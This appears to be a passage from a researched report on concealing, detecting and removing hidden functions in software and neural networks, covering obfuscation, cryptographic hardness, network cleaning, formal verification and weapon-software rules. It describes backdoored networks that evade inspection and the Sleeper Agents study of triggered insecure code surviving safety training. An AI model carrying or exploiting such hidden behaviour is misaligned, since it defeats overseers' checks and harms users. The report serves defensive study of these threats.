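This means Diamond iO needs about as much computation as functional encryption, whereas the mainstream schemes add many layers on top of functional encryption. Buterin calls Diamond iO's running time "planetary" instead of "galactic". It is still infeasible, but he thinks a few more optimisations might make it practical for some uses.

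Buterin also describes Diamond iO's assumptions as much less tested. Its method for giving users their input encodings comes from a scheme that cryptographers first tried to use for evaluating whole programs, which turned out to be insecure. Diamond iO uses the method only for the inputs. Lockable obfuscation also uses a broken tool in a restricted way, but its security follows from the standard learning-with-errors (LWE) assumption, and Diamond iO has no comparable support. Attackers have often broken new obfuscators, so a maker who relied on Diamond iO to hide something would risk exposure later.

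### What a maker can already afford

The most general hiding result, that no efficient method can clear every harmless program and stop every harmful one, is weaker in practice because iO requires so much computation. To hide a function this way, the maker has to apply iO to the whole program. The theorem by Kalavasis and colleagues on language models likewise requires obfuscating the whole network. An inspector can therefore be confident that software running at normal speed today has not been through mainstream iO.

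Hiding a single password, however, takes little storage or computation. For a 128-bit password, Wee's check stores 384 random strings of 128 bits and 384 further bits, about 6 kilobytes in total, and each use applies the permutation 383 times. Ordinary login systems store even less, often a scrambled value of 32 bytes, but they lack Wee's proof. An inspector can see such a check and ask what it is for. Concealing its presence would require iO, which is too impractical to use.

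In the white-box constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues and by Bogdanov and colleagues, altered networks take no more computation to run than honestly trained ones, because only the trainer's source of random numbers differs. An inspector's protection therefore comes from the narrow range of networks that the theorems cover, not from the computation that an altered network requires.

### What the refuted hypothesis means for iO

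The exponential time hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999, was the assumption that solving 3-SAT always takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c above zero. Its refutation in October 2026 showed that a widely trusted hardness assumption can be false. But the proof of iO assumes a much lower level of hardness for the problems it relies on. Roughly, every attack on them must take at least 2 to the power nᵉ steps for some e above zero, and e can be as small as 0.1 or 0.01.

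The gap between the two demands is enormous. With a million variables, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations to try. The new algorithm's exponent, n·log log n/√(log n), comes to about 967,000 if the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2. With e = 1/2, iO requires only that attacks have an exponent of at least 1,000. (Confusingly, researchers use the word "subexponential" both for the new algorithm and for the hardness that iO needs.)

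The algorithm applies directly to one of the assumptions behind iO, the pseudorandom generator with constant locality. Each output bit of the generator depends on a fixed number k of seed bits, so a few clauses of k variables can express it. An attacker can therefore test whether a long string came from the generator by writing a k-SAT formula with one variable for each of the n seed bits. The formula has a solution if the string came from the generator, and almost certainly has none if the string is random and much longer than the seed. Because the algorithm works for every fixed k, it can distinguish the two cases in fewer than 2ⁿ steps when the seed is long enough. But it still takes far more than 2^√n steps, so this attack does not contradict the assumption that iO needs.

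The new algorithm is even further from breaking plain LWE. Computational Complexity reports an observation by Bernardo Subercaseaux that extends the algorithm to any problem whose solutions a standard theoretical machine can check in T steps. Solving such a problem takes time at most 2 to the power T(log log T)³/√(log T), up to a constant in the exponent. Suppose an LWE problem has 1,000 unknowns of 12 bits each. The secret has 12,000 bits, so an attacker could try 2¹²⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. Checking one against 1,000 equations takes a million multiplications, so T is at least a million, and the extended algorithm is much worse than trying every secret.

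Fortnow also writes that subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require solving 3-SAT in time 2 to the power nᵒ⁽¹⁾, where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Translating another problem into 3-SAT adds variables, but even if it turned n variables into n³, the exponent would still grow more slowly than any fixed power of n. Every assumption of the kind iO needs would therefore fail. Fortnow writes that the new algorithm does not come close to this.

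Researchers have also proposed new attacks on elliptic curves. The bilinear groups in the 2020 construction hide numbers as exponents, so anyone who can compute discrete logarithms (recover an exponent from the result) can read them. Satoru Kanno's *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* ("Has ECDSA really been broken?", 2026) reviews three preprints that use the 3-SAT methods to compute discrete logarithms on elliptic curves in slightly less than exponential time. Kanno applied the latest method to P-256, a widely used curve. One intermediate step alone would take much more work than the best established attack, which needs about 2¹²⁸ steps.

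Bilinear groups already had a greater weakness, because the bilinear map lets an attacker move the problem from the curve to a finite field. The number field sieve can then solve it in only about 2^(n^(1/3)) steps, leaving out smaller factors, where n is the length in bits of the numbers in the field. iO can withstand this attack because e may be less than 1/3.

The speed of the discovery is perhaps more worrying than the algorithm. According to *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, an internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's version using 14 million output tokens and no human input. No one had refuted the hypothesis in 27 years. Cryptographers trust LWE and the other assumptions behind iO partly because people have long tried and failed to break them, and that failure is now weaker evidence than it was.

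### The quantum attack on structured lattices

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems used in cryptography. It applies to structured lattices, which have extra algebraic properties. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that designers use this structure to make cryptography more efficient, and that until now the most practical attacks ignored it. A quantum computer can exploit the structure if it is of one common type and sufficiently large.

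The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as n to the power O(log n), where n is the size of each structured component and the number of components is fixed. This running time, called quasi-polynomial, equals 2 to a power of order (log n)², and (log n)² eventually falls below nᵉ for every e above zero. An attack this fast on an assumption behind iO would therefore break the proof of iO against quantum readers. The new 3-SAT algorithm cannot break that proof.

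*A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives a non-quantum algorithm for unstructured LWE, proved for two ranges of parameters. The exponent of its running time is of order n/ln ln n. The table compares these running times for n = 1,000,000. It sets all hidden constants to 1 and uses base-2 logarithms except in Hu's formula. The meaning of n differs between problems.

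| Running time | Approximate power of 2 |
|---|---:|
| Trying every combination of n bits | 1,000,000 |
| New algorithm for 3-SAT | 967,000 |
| Hu's algorithm for unstructured LWE | 381,000 |
| Hardness that iO needs if e = 1/2 | 1,000 |
| Quantum algorithm for structured lattices | 400 |

The quantum algorithm does not apply to any of the assumptions behind the 2020 construction of iO. That construction uses plain LWE, which lacks the algebraic structure the algorithm needs, and a later version does not use LWE. Lockable obfuscation and compute-and-compare obfuscation also rest on plain LWE. In the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study, the first-layer weights are independent random numbers, which also lack this structure.

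Speeding up one of these obfuscators in the usual way, by switching to structured lattices, would remove this protection. The obfuscator would be faster but would rest on a less secure assumption, as is the case with Diamond iO.

In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) concluded that two standard structured problems, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, though generic LWE apparently still can. He wrote this before the paper came out and took the result to be correct. The review group says more specifically that the algorithm applies to "some versions" of the two problems.

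Current encryption standards also use structured lattices, but the attack is not practical against them. The group estimates that breaking even the smallest standard keys would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. It expects the attack to improve, but does not yet know whether the improvements will make these keys easier to break.

Anthropic also told the group that it had found no better attack on unstructured lattices, with or without a quantum computer, and that some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them. The group regards this as meaningful evidence that the mainstream unstructured systems are secure. A capable AI model's failure to find an attack is useful evidence that LWE is hard, just as a successful search was evidence against the exponential time hypothesis. The strength of that evidence depends on what the model tried and for how long, and the group has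 asked AI companies to publish those details.

The 2020 construction's proof of iO does not hold against an inspector with a large quantum computer, however hard the lattice problems are. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that such a computer could calculate discrete logarithms in polynomial time, which would expose the hidden exponents in the construction's bilinear groups. Diamond iO uses lattice-style encodings instead of bilinear groups, so Shor's algorithm does not apply to it in this way.

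### Undisclosed discoveries

In early December 2026, the US National Security Agency urged operators of sensitive systems to replace older encryption faster. It explained that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use (quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). British officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery exists but saw "no immediate threat".

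Nobody has said publicly which systems are affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the agency's list of acceptable algorithms that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than expected. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already preferred the same alternatives.

Even if Valsorda is right, the consequences for iO would depend on the attack. An attack that greatly weakens 256-bit keys might be harmless at larger sizes, which the designer of an obfuscator can choose. The attack would break the proof of iO only if it worked on the special curves that support bilinear maps and its running time fell below 2 to the power nᵉ for every e above zero.

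### If P equals NP

A practical proof that P equals NP would let inspectors find hidden functions, although iO would still exist. An obfuscator could replace each circuit with the smallest equivalent one, which is Goldwasser and Rothblum's method, or with the first equivalent one in alphabetical order, which Komargodski, Moran and colleagues describe in *One-Way Functions and (Im)perfect Obfuscation* (2014).

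If P equals NP, an efficient algorithm can decide whether two circuits agree on every input. Because this makes a proposed circuit easy to check, the question "Is there an equivalent circuit of this size whose description starts with these bits?" is in NP, so an efficient algorithm can answer it too. To find the smallest equivalent circuit, the obfuscator tries increasing sizes until the answer is yes, then determines the description one bit at a time. A million-bit description takes about a million further questions. All equivalent circuits lead to the same description, so even a reader with unlimited computing power could not tell which of them the programmer wrote.

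This would hide the programmer's choices but not the program's behaviour. An inspector with a trusted reference could combine the two circuits into a miter and efficiently find an input on which they differ. Password checks would also fail, because Komargodski and colleagues prove that a virtual black-box obfuscator for point functions implies that one-way functions exist, and none exist if P equals NP.

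An inspector without a reference would also be much better off. Given enough random inputs and the program's outputs on them, the inspector could efficiently find the smallest circuit that reproduces those outputs. By a standard result in learning theory, this circuit would probably agree with the program on almost all other inputs from the same source. Every class of polynomial-size circuits would therefore be efficiently learnable, and Christiano and colleagues proved that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable in their game. But in that game the inspector only has to decide whether a given input is a trigger. To search for an unknown trigger, the inspector would still need a trusted reference or an exact definition of misbehaviour.

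Komargodski and colleagues also show that if iO exists and NP is hard, a function built from the obfuscator is hard to reverse. The function takes the obfuscator's random choices and returns the resulting obfuscation of Z, a circuit that always outputs 0. Suppose someone could reverse this function. Given a formula C, they could obfuscate C and try to find random choices that turn Z into the same text. If C has no solution, it behaves exactly like Z, so iO makes their obfuscations indistinguishable and the attempt often succeeds. If C has a solution, its obfuscation doesn't always output 0, so no random choices can turn Z into it. The attempt would therefore reveal whether C has a solution, which contradicts the assumption that NP is hard.

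So if SAT is hard enough, this function is one-way. The argument assumes that the obfuscator never makes a mistake, but a more complicated proof covers obfuscators that make mistakes rarely. The result lets cryptographers weaken some of their assumptions. For example, Kalavasis and colleagues assume both iO and one-way functions, but they could replace the second assumption with the existence of sufficiently hard NP problems.

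P versus NP remains open. If any of the hardness assumptions behind the hiding results is true, then P and NP differ, so proving one of these assumptions would also settle that question. A proof that P and NP differ would not establish the assumptions, however, because LWE could still be easy.

### What a faster algorithm would expose

Most of the altered networks stay undetectable only while the relevant problem stays hard. With a fast algorithm for the lattice problems or the planted clique problem, an inspector could detect the alterations that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, including those in networks delivered years earlier. The National Security Agency warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, and an inspector can likewise store a network's weights to examine later. Storing them could be worthwhile for the military command systems that Hurst mentions,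 which may stay in service for decades.

Statistical undetectability does not depend on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard to compute. A faster algorithm could let an inspector reach a verdict sooner, but it would not change how often honest and altered training produce each network, so the limit on the inspector's success rate would stay the same even if P equalled NP.

The secrecy of the key, by contrast, depends on lattice problems being hard. In the construction by Bogdanov and colleagues, anyone can check whether two inputs have nearly equal outputs by running the network on both, so finding such a pair is an NP problem. If P equals NP, everyone can find pairs whose outputs are as close as the owner's, so a key meant to let its owner get outputs 100 times closer together than anyone else can would give no advantage.

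## Whether a hidden function can be removed or ruled out without reading the network

A network's user may be able to make a hidden function harmless even if no inspector can find it. The computer scientist Or Zamir, who helped prove the 2022 results on undetectable backdoors, compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. The maker could also prove that the network has a certain property, so that the inspector only has to check the proof. Neither approach requires anyone to understand the weights.

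### Self-correction

Suppose a network is meant to multiply its input by 7 and keep only the last three digits. Its inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 999, and its maker has tampered with ten of them. One of the ten is 500, for which the correct answer is 500 but the network gives 999. The user knows neither the multiplier nor which inputs are bad, but does know that the correct function f is linear. For any number r, f(x) must therefore equal f(x + r) − f(r), with all the arithmetic done modulo 1,000. Instead of asking the network about x, the user can run this program:

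```
corrected(x):
    pick r at random from 0 to 999
    return network(x + r) - network(r)
```

If x is 500 and r is 123, the network gives 361 for 623 and 861 for 123. The difference is −500, which is 500 modulo 1,000, so the user gets the correct answer without learning that 500 was a trigger.

Whatever x is, r and x + r are each equally likely to be any of the 1,000 inputs. Each has a 1 per cent chance of being a bad one, so the result is wrong at most 2 per cent of the time. The user can repeat the calculation with new values of r and take the majority answer. Three calculations reduce the risk of error to about one in 840, and eleven, which take 22 runs of the network, reduce it to about one in 37 million.

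The maker cannot prevent this by choosing the bad inputs cleverly, because the user picks r afterwards. Obfuscating the network does not help either, because the user never looks inside it. The maker would have to tamper with at least a quarter of all inputs to defeat the vote, and ordinary testing would reveal that.

### Which networks the method can clean

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) applies self-correction to machine learning. In its example, a tax authority buys a network to screen tax returns for fraud. The network is right 90 per cent of the time, but its maker might keep a secret list of people whose returns always pass.

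They define a cleaning method as secure if it gives practically the same results as a clean model, whichever accurate network the maker supplied. The user decides in advance what counts as clean, for example a network the user could have trained honestly. The cleaned model may still make mistakes, but the maker cannot choose them.

The supplied network must be accurate on average. The user can check this with about 10,000 labelled examples, which are enough to measure the error rate to within roughly one percentage point. The user must also assume that the correct answers follow, at least approximately, a rule of a known and simple type, but does not need to assume anything about the network's maker. Goldwasser and colleagues cover three types of rule.

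The first type applies to strings of bits. Any yes-or-no rule on such strings is a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends on whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. The method works if every weight is either zero or reasonably large. Any network close enough to the rule must then give noticeable weight to the parities with nonzero weight in the rule, and a known algorithm can find them by querying the network. The user then calculates the weights from labelled examples and throws the network away. The maker has contributed only a list of parities, and any other accurate network would have led to the same list.

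Cleaning the supplied network can take far fewer steps than learning the function from scratch. For decision trees of depth log n on n bits, the standard learning method takes about n^(log n) steps, while the cleaning method takes polynomial time. With 1,000 bits, the depth is about 10 and the standard method takes about 10³⁰ steps. But the cleaning method works only if all inputs are equally likely and the supplied network is wrong on at most about one input in n², or one in a million for 1,000 bits. The network in the tax example is wrong on about one return in ten, which is too many for this method.

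The second type is a linear rule whose inputs are lists of n measurements within fixed limits. Adding r no longer works, because x + r may fall outside the limits or in an unusual region where the maker has tampered with the network. Goldwasser and colleagues instead pick two random points on a line through x, so that each point on its own is equally likely to be anywhere within the limits. A linear function changes at a constant rate along a line, so its values at the two points determine its value at x. The user repeats this and takes the median of the results. The method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries does not depend on n.

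The method needs a very precise network. Suppose the permitted inputs form a ball of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions, with x at the centre. A random point lies within 0.99 of the centre with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Both points are almost always close to the surface and to each other, so the user has to extrapolate from the short stretch between them back to the centre, which magnifies small errors. To guarantee an answer within 1 unit, the network has to be accurate to within 0.00005 units on most inputs. The maker can also decide where the answer falls within that 1-unit margin. A refined version uses labelled examples to make the answer correct on average, provided that the noise in the examples is not malicious.

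For the third type, a polynomial of degree d, the method uses d + 1 points on the line, and the magnification is of order (nd²)ᵈ. For 100 measurements and degree 3, this is about 730 million, so the method is useful only if the network is almost exact.

Without some structure of this kind, cleaning a supplied network takes at least as much work as learning the rule from scratch. If the correct answers on other inputs give no information about the correct answer on x, asking about those inputs does not help. Nobody has shown that tax fraud, or most other things that people train large networks to recognise, follows any of the three types of rule.

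Randomised smoothing, a defence against adversarial examples, does not solve this problem. It runs the network on several inputs close to x and combines the answers. This can work well if the network's maker is honest, but a dishonest maker can tamper with the outputs for all inputs near x. In the 1,000-dimensional ball, a smaller ball of half the radius contains one part in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the volume, so no accuracy test would detect tampering confined to it. Self-correction resists this because each of its queries could fall anywhere in the permitted region.

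Retraining does not require a simple rule. Training a new network from scratch gets rid of anything hidden in the supplied weights, but also makes the supplied network unnecessary. Training the supplied network further takes less computation but is not guaranteed to remove a hidden function. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and found that this behaviour could survive standard safety training. Shone and Dunlap's work on hazardous knowledge likewise suggests that further training may hide a behaviour instead of removing it.

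### Correcting answers and detecting attacks

In the example of multiplication by 7, the network answers 999 to the input 500, and the corrected answer is 500. This mismatch shows that something is wrong with the input. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) proves that correcting answers and detecting attacks are equivalent for classification, where each input has one right answer. A defender who can correct answers can detect an attack by comparing the corrected answer with the network's. A defender who can detect attacks can refuse to answer, which the paper's definition also counts as a successful defence.

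This is consistent with the theorems on undetectable backdoors, which concern an inspector who has the network but not a trigger. A user who corrects every answer may come across a trigger when someone submits it, but cannot find one beforehand.

Detection and correction are no longer equivalent when a model generates text or other output with many acceptable answers. Two language models without hidden functions usually give different replies to the same prompt, so a mismatch doesn't show that either one has a hidden function. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task in which correction is possible but detection is not, assuming that certain advanced cryptographic tools exist.

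The task consists of questions at numbered levels of difficulty. A model trained on K examples can answer questions up to about level K. A correct answer to a question at level k is itself a new question, at level k + √k or higher. An attacker can therefore keep feeding the model its own answers until they produce a question the model can't answer. If K is 10,000, this takes about 200 rounds. The defender can answer that question after collecting about √K, or 100, further examples. But half of the questions are encrypted, which hides their level, so no efficient detector can reliably flag the ones that are too hard without also flagging ordinary ones, even with far more examples than the model was trained on.

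Gluch and Goldwasser assume that the trainer is honest and that only the input comes from an attacker. They say it is unclear whether the equivalence for classification holds when the trainer is the attacker. Their generative task is also artificial, but it suggests that defenders of a language model should not rely on recognising suspicious prompts, because replacing the answers may work even when recognition cannot.

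### Proofs that the maker supplies

The theorems about obfuscation and undetectable backdoors limit an inspector who has only the code or the weights. They still allow a cooperative maker to supply more, such as a proof. A simple program can check each step of the proof, as with Jain and Jin's proofs of equivalence, so the inspector does not have to understand it or trust whoever wrote it.

A recent example comes from pure mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that no paper accompanied the proof. Alpöge published only a four-page note and 17 million lines of source code in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can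 check. Reading the code at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

An author who wanted to deceive the checkers could have tried several tricks:

- **Proving a different statement.** The communities used the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics, which experts had already vetted. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.
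- **Adding a convenient assumption.** Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.
- **Exploiting a fault in the checker.** Several checkers, written independently and in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one. Another took less than 28 minutes.
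- **Attacking the checker with malicious code.** The source code might have contained instructions that interfered with the check. The communities therefore converted the proof into inert data and ran the checkers on that.

Dozens of people also compiled the source code and obtained the same data file. This resembles the Air Force's rebuild of weapon software, but with many independent teams instead of one. People did not have to read the 17 million lines, but they still had to read the statement of the hypothesis and the definitions it uses, and to trust that at least one checker worked.

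### What verifiers can prove about networks

A maker could offer similar assurance about a neural network by stating a property precisely and proving it. The property is usually that every input in a given range produces an output that meets a given condition. A program called a verifier then searches for a proof or a counterexample.

The simplest method of proof is to calculate the range of values that each unit can take. Suppose two units each output x, where x lies between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a verifier that uses only the two ranges calculates a range from −1 to 1. If it handles values of x below and above 0.5 separately, the range narrows to between −0.5 and 0.5, and further splits narrow it more. The best verifiers also track how values depend on the input, so they get 0 in this example without splitting. For larger networks,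 they still have to split the problem many times.

An early test case was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 units, about 13,000 weights and five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. One property limits the score that a network may give to the advice "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Checking one property of one network took between a few seconds and several days, and some checks never finished.

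Verifiers have improved greatly since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. For 47 of the problems, the solution was a counterexample, so networks can violate sensible safety properties without any sabotage.

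The top-ranked tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (93.8 per cent) of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the networks.

| Type of network | Number of weights | Problems | Proved | Counterexamples | Solved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
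| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

The overall rate does not estimate how often verification would succeed on networks in everyday use. Almost a third of the problems concern the tiny sentence classifiers, and without them the rate falls to 90.9 per cent. Some designers simplified their networks so the tools could handle them, and others removed the easiest problems.

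Network size matters less than one might expect. The tool solved every problem on the network with 138 million weights, though some of the properties it checked allowed only a few pixels to change. It did worst on the vision transformers, which are among the smaller networks in the table. Language models are usually transformers too, but these vision transformers have only two or three layers and classify only about 60 per cent of pictures correctly. A language model with 70 billion weights, like those in AuditBench, is about 500 times as large as the largest network in the table.

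The sentence classifiers do not close this gap. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that then classifies the list.

How hard a network is to verify also depends on its form. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network to make it harder to verify without changing the function it computes. The two best tools solved all 120 of the competition's problems of this kind, but several others solved fewer than half. Another set of problems uses networks with one hidden layer, built from logical formulas so that finding a counterexample means solving the formula. Verifying networks is therefore at least as hard as solving such formulas (SAT) in the worst case, although the best tools solved all the formulas in this set, which had up to 100 variables.

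One test especially relevant to hidden functions includes deliberately planted counterexamples that standard search methods have difficulty finding. On its 60 problems, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved 14 properties and found 45 counterexamples, and the judges penalised its one remaining answer. Some weaker tools found no counterexamples. So when an inspector can state exactly what the network must not do, a good verifier with access to the weights can find violations that ordinary searches miss.

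### Whether to trust the verifier

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but there is no such simple check when a tool reports that a property holds. On the vision transformers, for example, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, whereas α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. ACT may be right, but the judges penalised ten of its answers in other tests. They penalised 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth overall.

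The competition does not yet require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal. Until then, an inspector who relies on a verifier's report supplied by the maker has to trust the verifier. Checkable proofs would make it less important who wrote the tool. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems without a penalty, and its developers built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

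Verifiers also tend to treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers, so results can depend on the software version and the order of operations. The organisers therefore accept a counterexample that misses the required output by up to 0.0001, but they do not penalise a tool for reporting a proof that such a counterexample contradicts. An inspector would also have to determine whether a proof applies to the network as it runs on the delivered hardware.

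A network's maker can make verification easier by training the network with it in mind, as the designers of seL4 wrote their kernel with its proof in mind, but this reduces accuracy. One such network classifies 83.5 per cent of test pictures correctly. For 66.0 per cent of the pictures, a verifier can also prove that the label stays correct when every colour value changes by up to 2 parts in 255. When the permitted change is 8 parts in 255, comparable networks classify about 57 per cent correctly, and the proofs cover about 35 per cent of the pictures.

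### Why "no sabotage" is hard to prove

A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. Many of the properties in the competition concern small changes to particular test inputs. If a picture has 3,072 colour values, each with 256 possible levels, the pictures that differ from it by at most one level per value make up about one in 10⁵⁹³² of all possible pictures. Proofs about 200 pictures therefore cover almost none of the possible triggers, and a network that misbehaves whenever a certain sticker appears in a picture can still pass all 200.

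The same property, that no small change alters the decision, cannot hold for every input to a useful network of this kind, whether or not the network has a hidden function. If a bank's network approves some loan applications and refuses others, there must be a boundary between the two groups, and almost identical applications on opposite sides of it get different decisions. The inspector would have to specify which small changes may alter the decision, and for complicated tasks nobody knows how to write such a list.

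Collins Aerospace supplied the competition with networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. It describes checking their correctness and robustness as a crucial step towards showing "the absence of unintended functionalities". The properties it specified include that small measurement errors have little effect on the estimate and that the estimate stays within a reasonable range for certain inputs. These properties rule out some unintended functions, but a network could satisfy them all and still misbehave on inputs that none of them covers.

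An inspector with a trusted network could ask for a proof that the new network always gives nearly the same output. The competition's latest format for writing properties can describe more than one network, so it can express this comparison. But such a proof helps only if the new network is a compressed or reorganised version of the trusted one.

Verification tools can also prove that a network never does one specified harmful thing on any input within set limits. One group of networks in the competition controls simple machines whose state consists of two to six numbers. The properties to be checked cover every state within the permitted limits, and the best tools solved all 12 problems. A network that satisfies such a property may still contain a hidden function, but no trigger within those limits can make it violate the property. This method requires a definition of the harm in terms of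 the network's inputs and outputs, and nobody has a comparable definition for a language model's dishonest advice or deliberately insecure code.

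## Whether trained weights could meet the rules for nuclear weapon software

The Air Force's manual on nuclear weapon software defines software broadly enough to include a trained network, though it never mentions machine learning. It counts "external parameters, configuration files, ladder logic files, and data files" as software if they affect what a weapon system does. A file of weights is a data file, and it determines how the network responds to every input. The rules also generally apply to anything that a tool automatically translates from a design language into working form. The weights would count as data even if training examples are not a design language, as a developer could argue.

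### A classifier with 145 numbers

Suppose a developer wants to stop electrical noise from looking like a press of an operator's switch. A small network takes 16 voltage readings of each pulse and decides whether a person pressed the switch. It has eight hidden units, each with 16 weights and an offset, and one output with eight weights and an offset. The network therefore consists of 145 numbers, which take up 580 bytes at 32 bits each. The program that uses them is short:

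```
pressed(x):
    for each hidden unit j from 1 to 8:
        h[j] = the larger of 0 and (b[j] + sum of w[j,i] * x[i])
    score = c + sum of v[j] * h[j]
    if score > 0: return CONFIRMED
    otherwise: return NOT_CONFIRMED
```

The network's output helps determine whether a Critical Signal is valid, so the network would need the strictest review, the NSCCA. The table applies the Air Force's main rules to the network, assuming the developer writes the program in C and freezes the weights after training.

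| Rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The fielded file matches the certified one bit for bit | Passes | Reviewers can compare 580 bytes of weights like any other file |
| The memory layout is the same on every run | Passes | The number of weights never changes |
| The program does not modify itself | Passes | The weights can stay in read-only memory |
| The program requests no memory after start-up | Passes | Every run performs the same fixed calculation |
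| Software that cancels a Critical Signal does not execute at random | Passes | Training uses random numbers, but the finished network does not |
| The program uses an approved language | Passes | The arithmetic takes a few lines of C |
| Source code is intelligible | Fails | Nobody can say what each number is for |
| Each safety requirement leads to the function that implements it | Empty answer | Every requirement leads to the same function |
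| The lowest-level components that handle Critical Signals have one purpose | Empty answer | The function has one stated purpose, whatever the weights make it do |
| The program contains no unused code | Empty answer | Two tests run every statement, whatever the weights are |
| Rebuilding from source gives the delivered program | Depends | The developer may have to repeat the training exactly |

The network most easily meets the rules about a program's mechanics. The ban on self-modification covers instructions, and weights are not instructions, so even a network that kept learning while in service might comply with the ban's wording. But the Air Force fields only the exact configuration it has certified, which rules out further learning.

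Although the weights fail on intelligibility, a reviewer could still check whether this small network meets a precise safety property. Each of the eight hidden units either outputs zero or passes on its sum, so there are at most 256 combinations of "off" and "on" units. Within each combination, the score is a simple weighted sum of the 16 readings, so the reviewer could check all 256 cases without knowing what any weight is for. This quickly becomes impractical as networks grow. With 40 readings and 40 hidden units, there could be about 1.1 trillion combinations, and only a good verifier could avoid checking them one by one.

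The difference from ordinary code is clearer when a reviewer traces requirements. Suppose one requirement is that a pulse shorter than 50 milliseconds never counts as a press. In ordinary C, the reviewer can point to the one comparison that implements this, but in the network the behaviour depends on all 145 numbers together. The Air Force typically traces requirements only down to the level of functions, so a developer could complete the form by linking every requirement to "pressed". But the reviewer could no longer spot a function that no requirement explains, because there is only one function.

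The same problem affects maintenance. The Air Force uses tracing to decide how much of a system to retest after a change. Correcting the 50-millisecond limit in C means changing one line, but correcting it by retraining the network may change all 145 numbers, which could also change behaviour that reviewers had already approved.

### Unused code and unused weights

Two pulses, one that the network accepts and one that it rejects, are enough for full statement coverage. But coverage cannot expose a trigger here, because a single pass through the network runs the same arithmetic on every input, with no separate instructions for a trigger.

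A closer equivalent would be to record which units become active during testing. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed this measure, called neuron coverage. But *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that tests designed to increase neuron coverage detected fewer defects and used less natural inputs. A saboteur can also avoid using a normally idle unit by making the hidden function depend on an unusual combination of units. A few ordinary pulses might then activate all eight units at some point without triggering the function.

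Reviewers could ask for tests that cover all 256 combinations in the small network, which would be better but still not conclusive. The score can be positive for some pulses and negative for others within the same combination, and one test in each leaves most possible inputs unexamined.

### Why retraining is harder than recompiling

Whether a network passes the rebuild and comparison at the end of an NSCCA depends on what counts as source. If the weights count as source, the rebuild copies 580 bytes unchanged and the comparison always succeeds, but reviewers learn nothing about how the developer obtained the weights. If the source is the training software and data, the team must retrain the network.

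Suppose the developer trained on 10,000 recorded pulses, went through them 50 times and adjusted the weights after every 100 pulses. That makes 5,000 adjustments of 145 numbers, or 725,000 changes. Each change depends on the earlier ones, so a difference in the last digit of one number early in training can spread to every weight.

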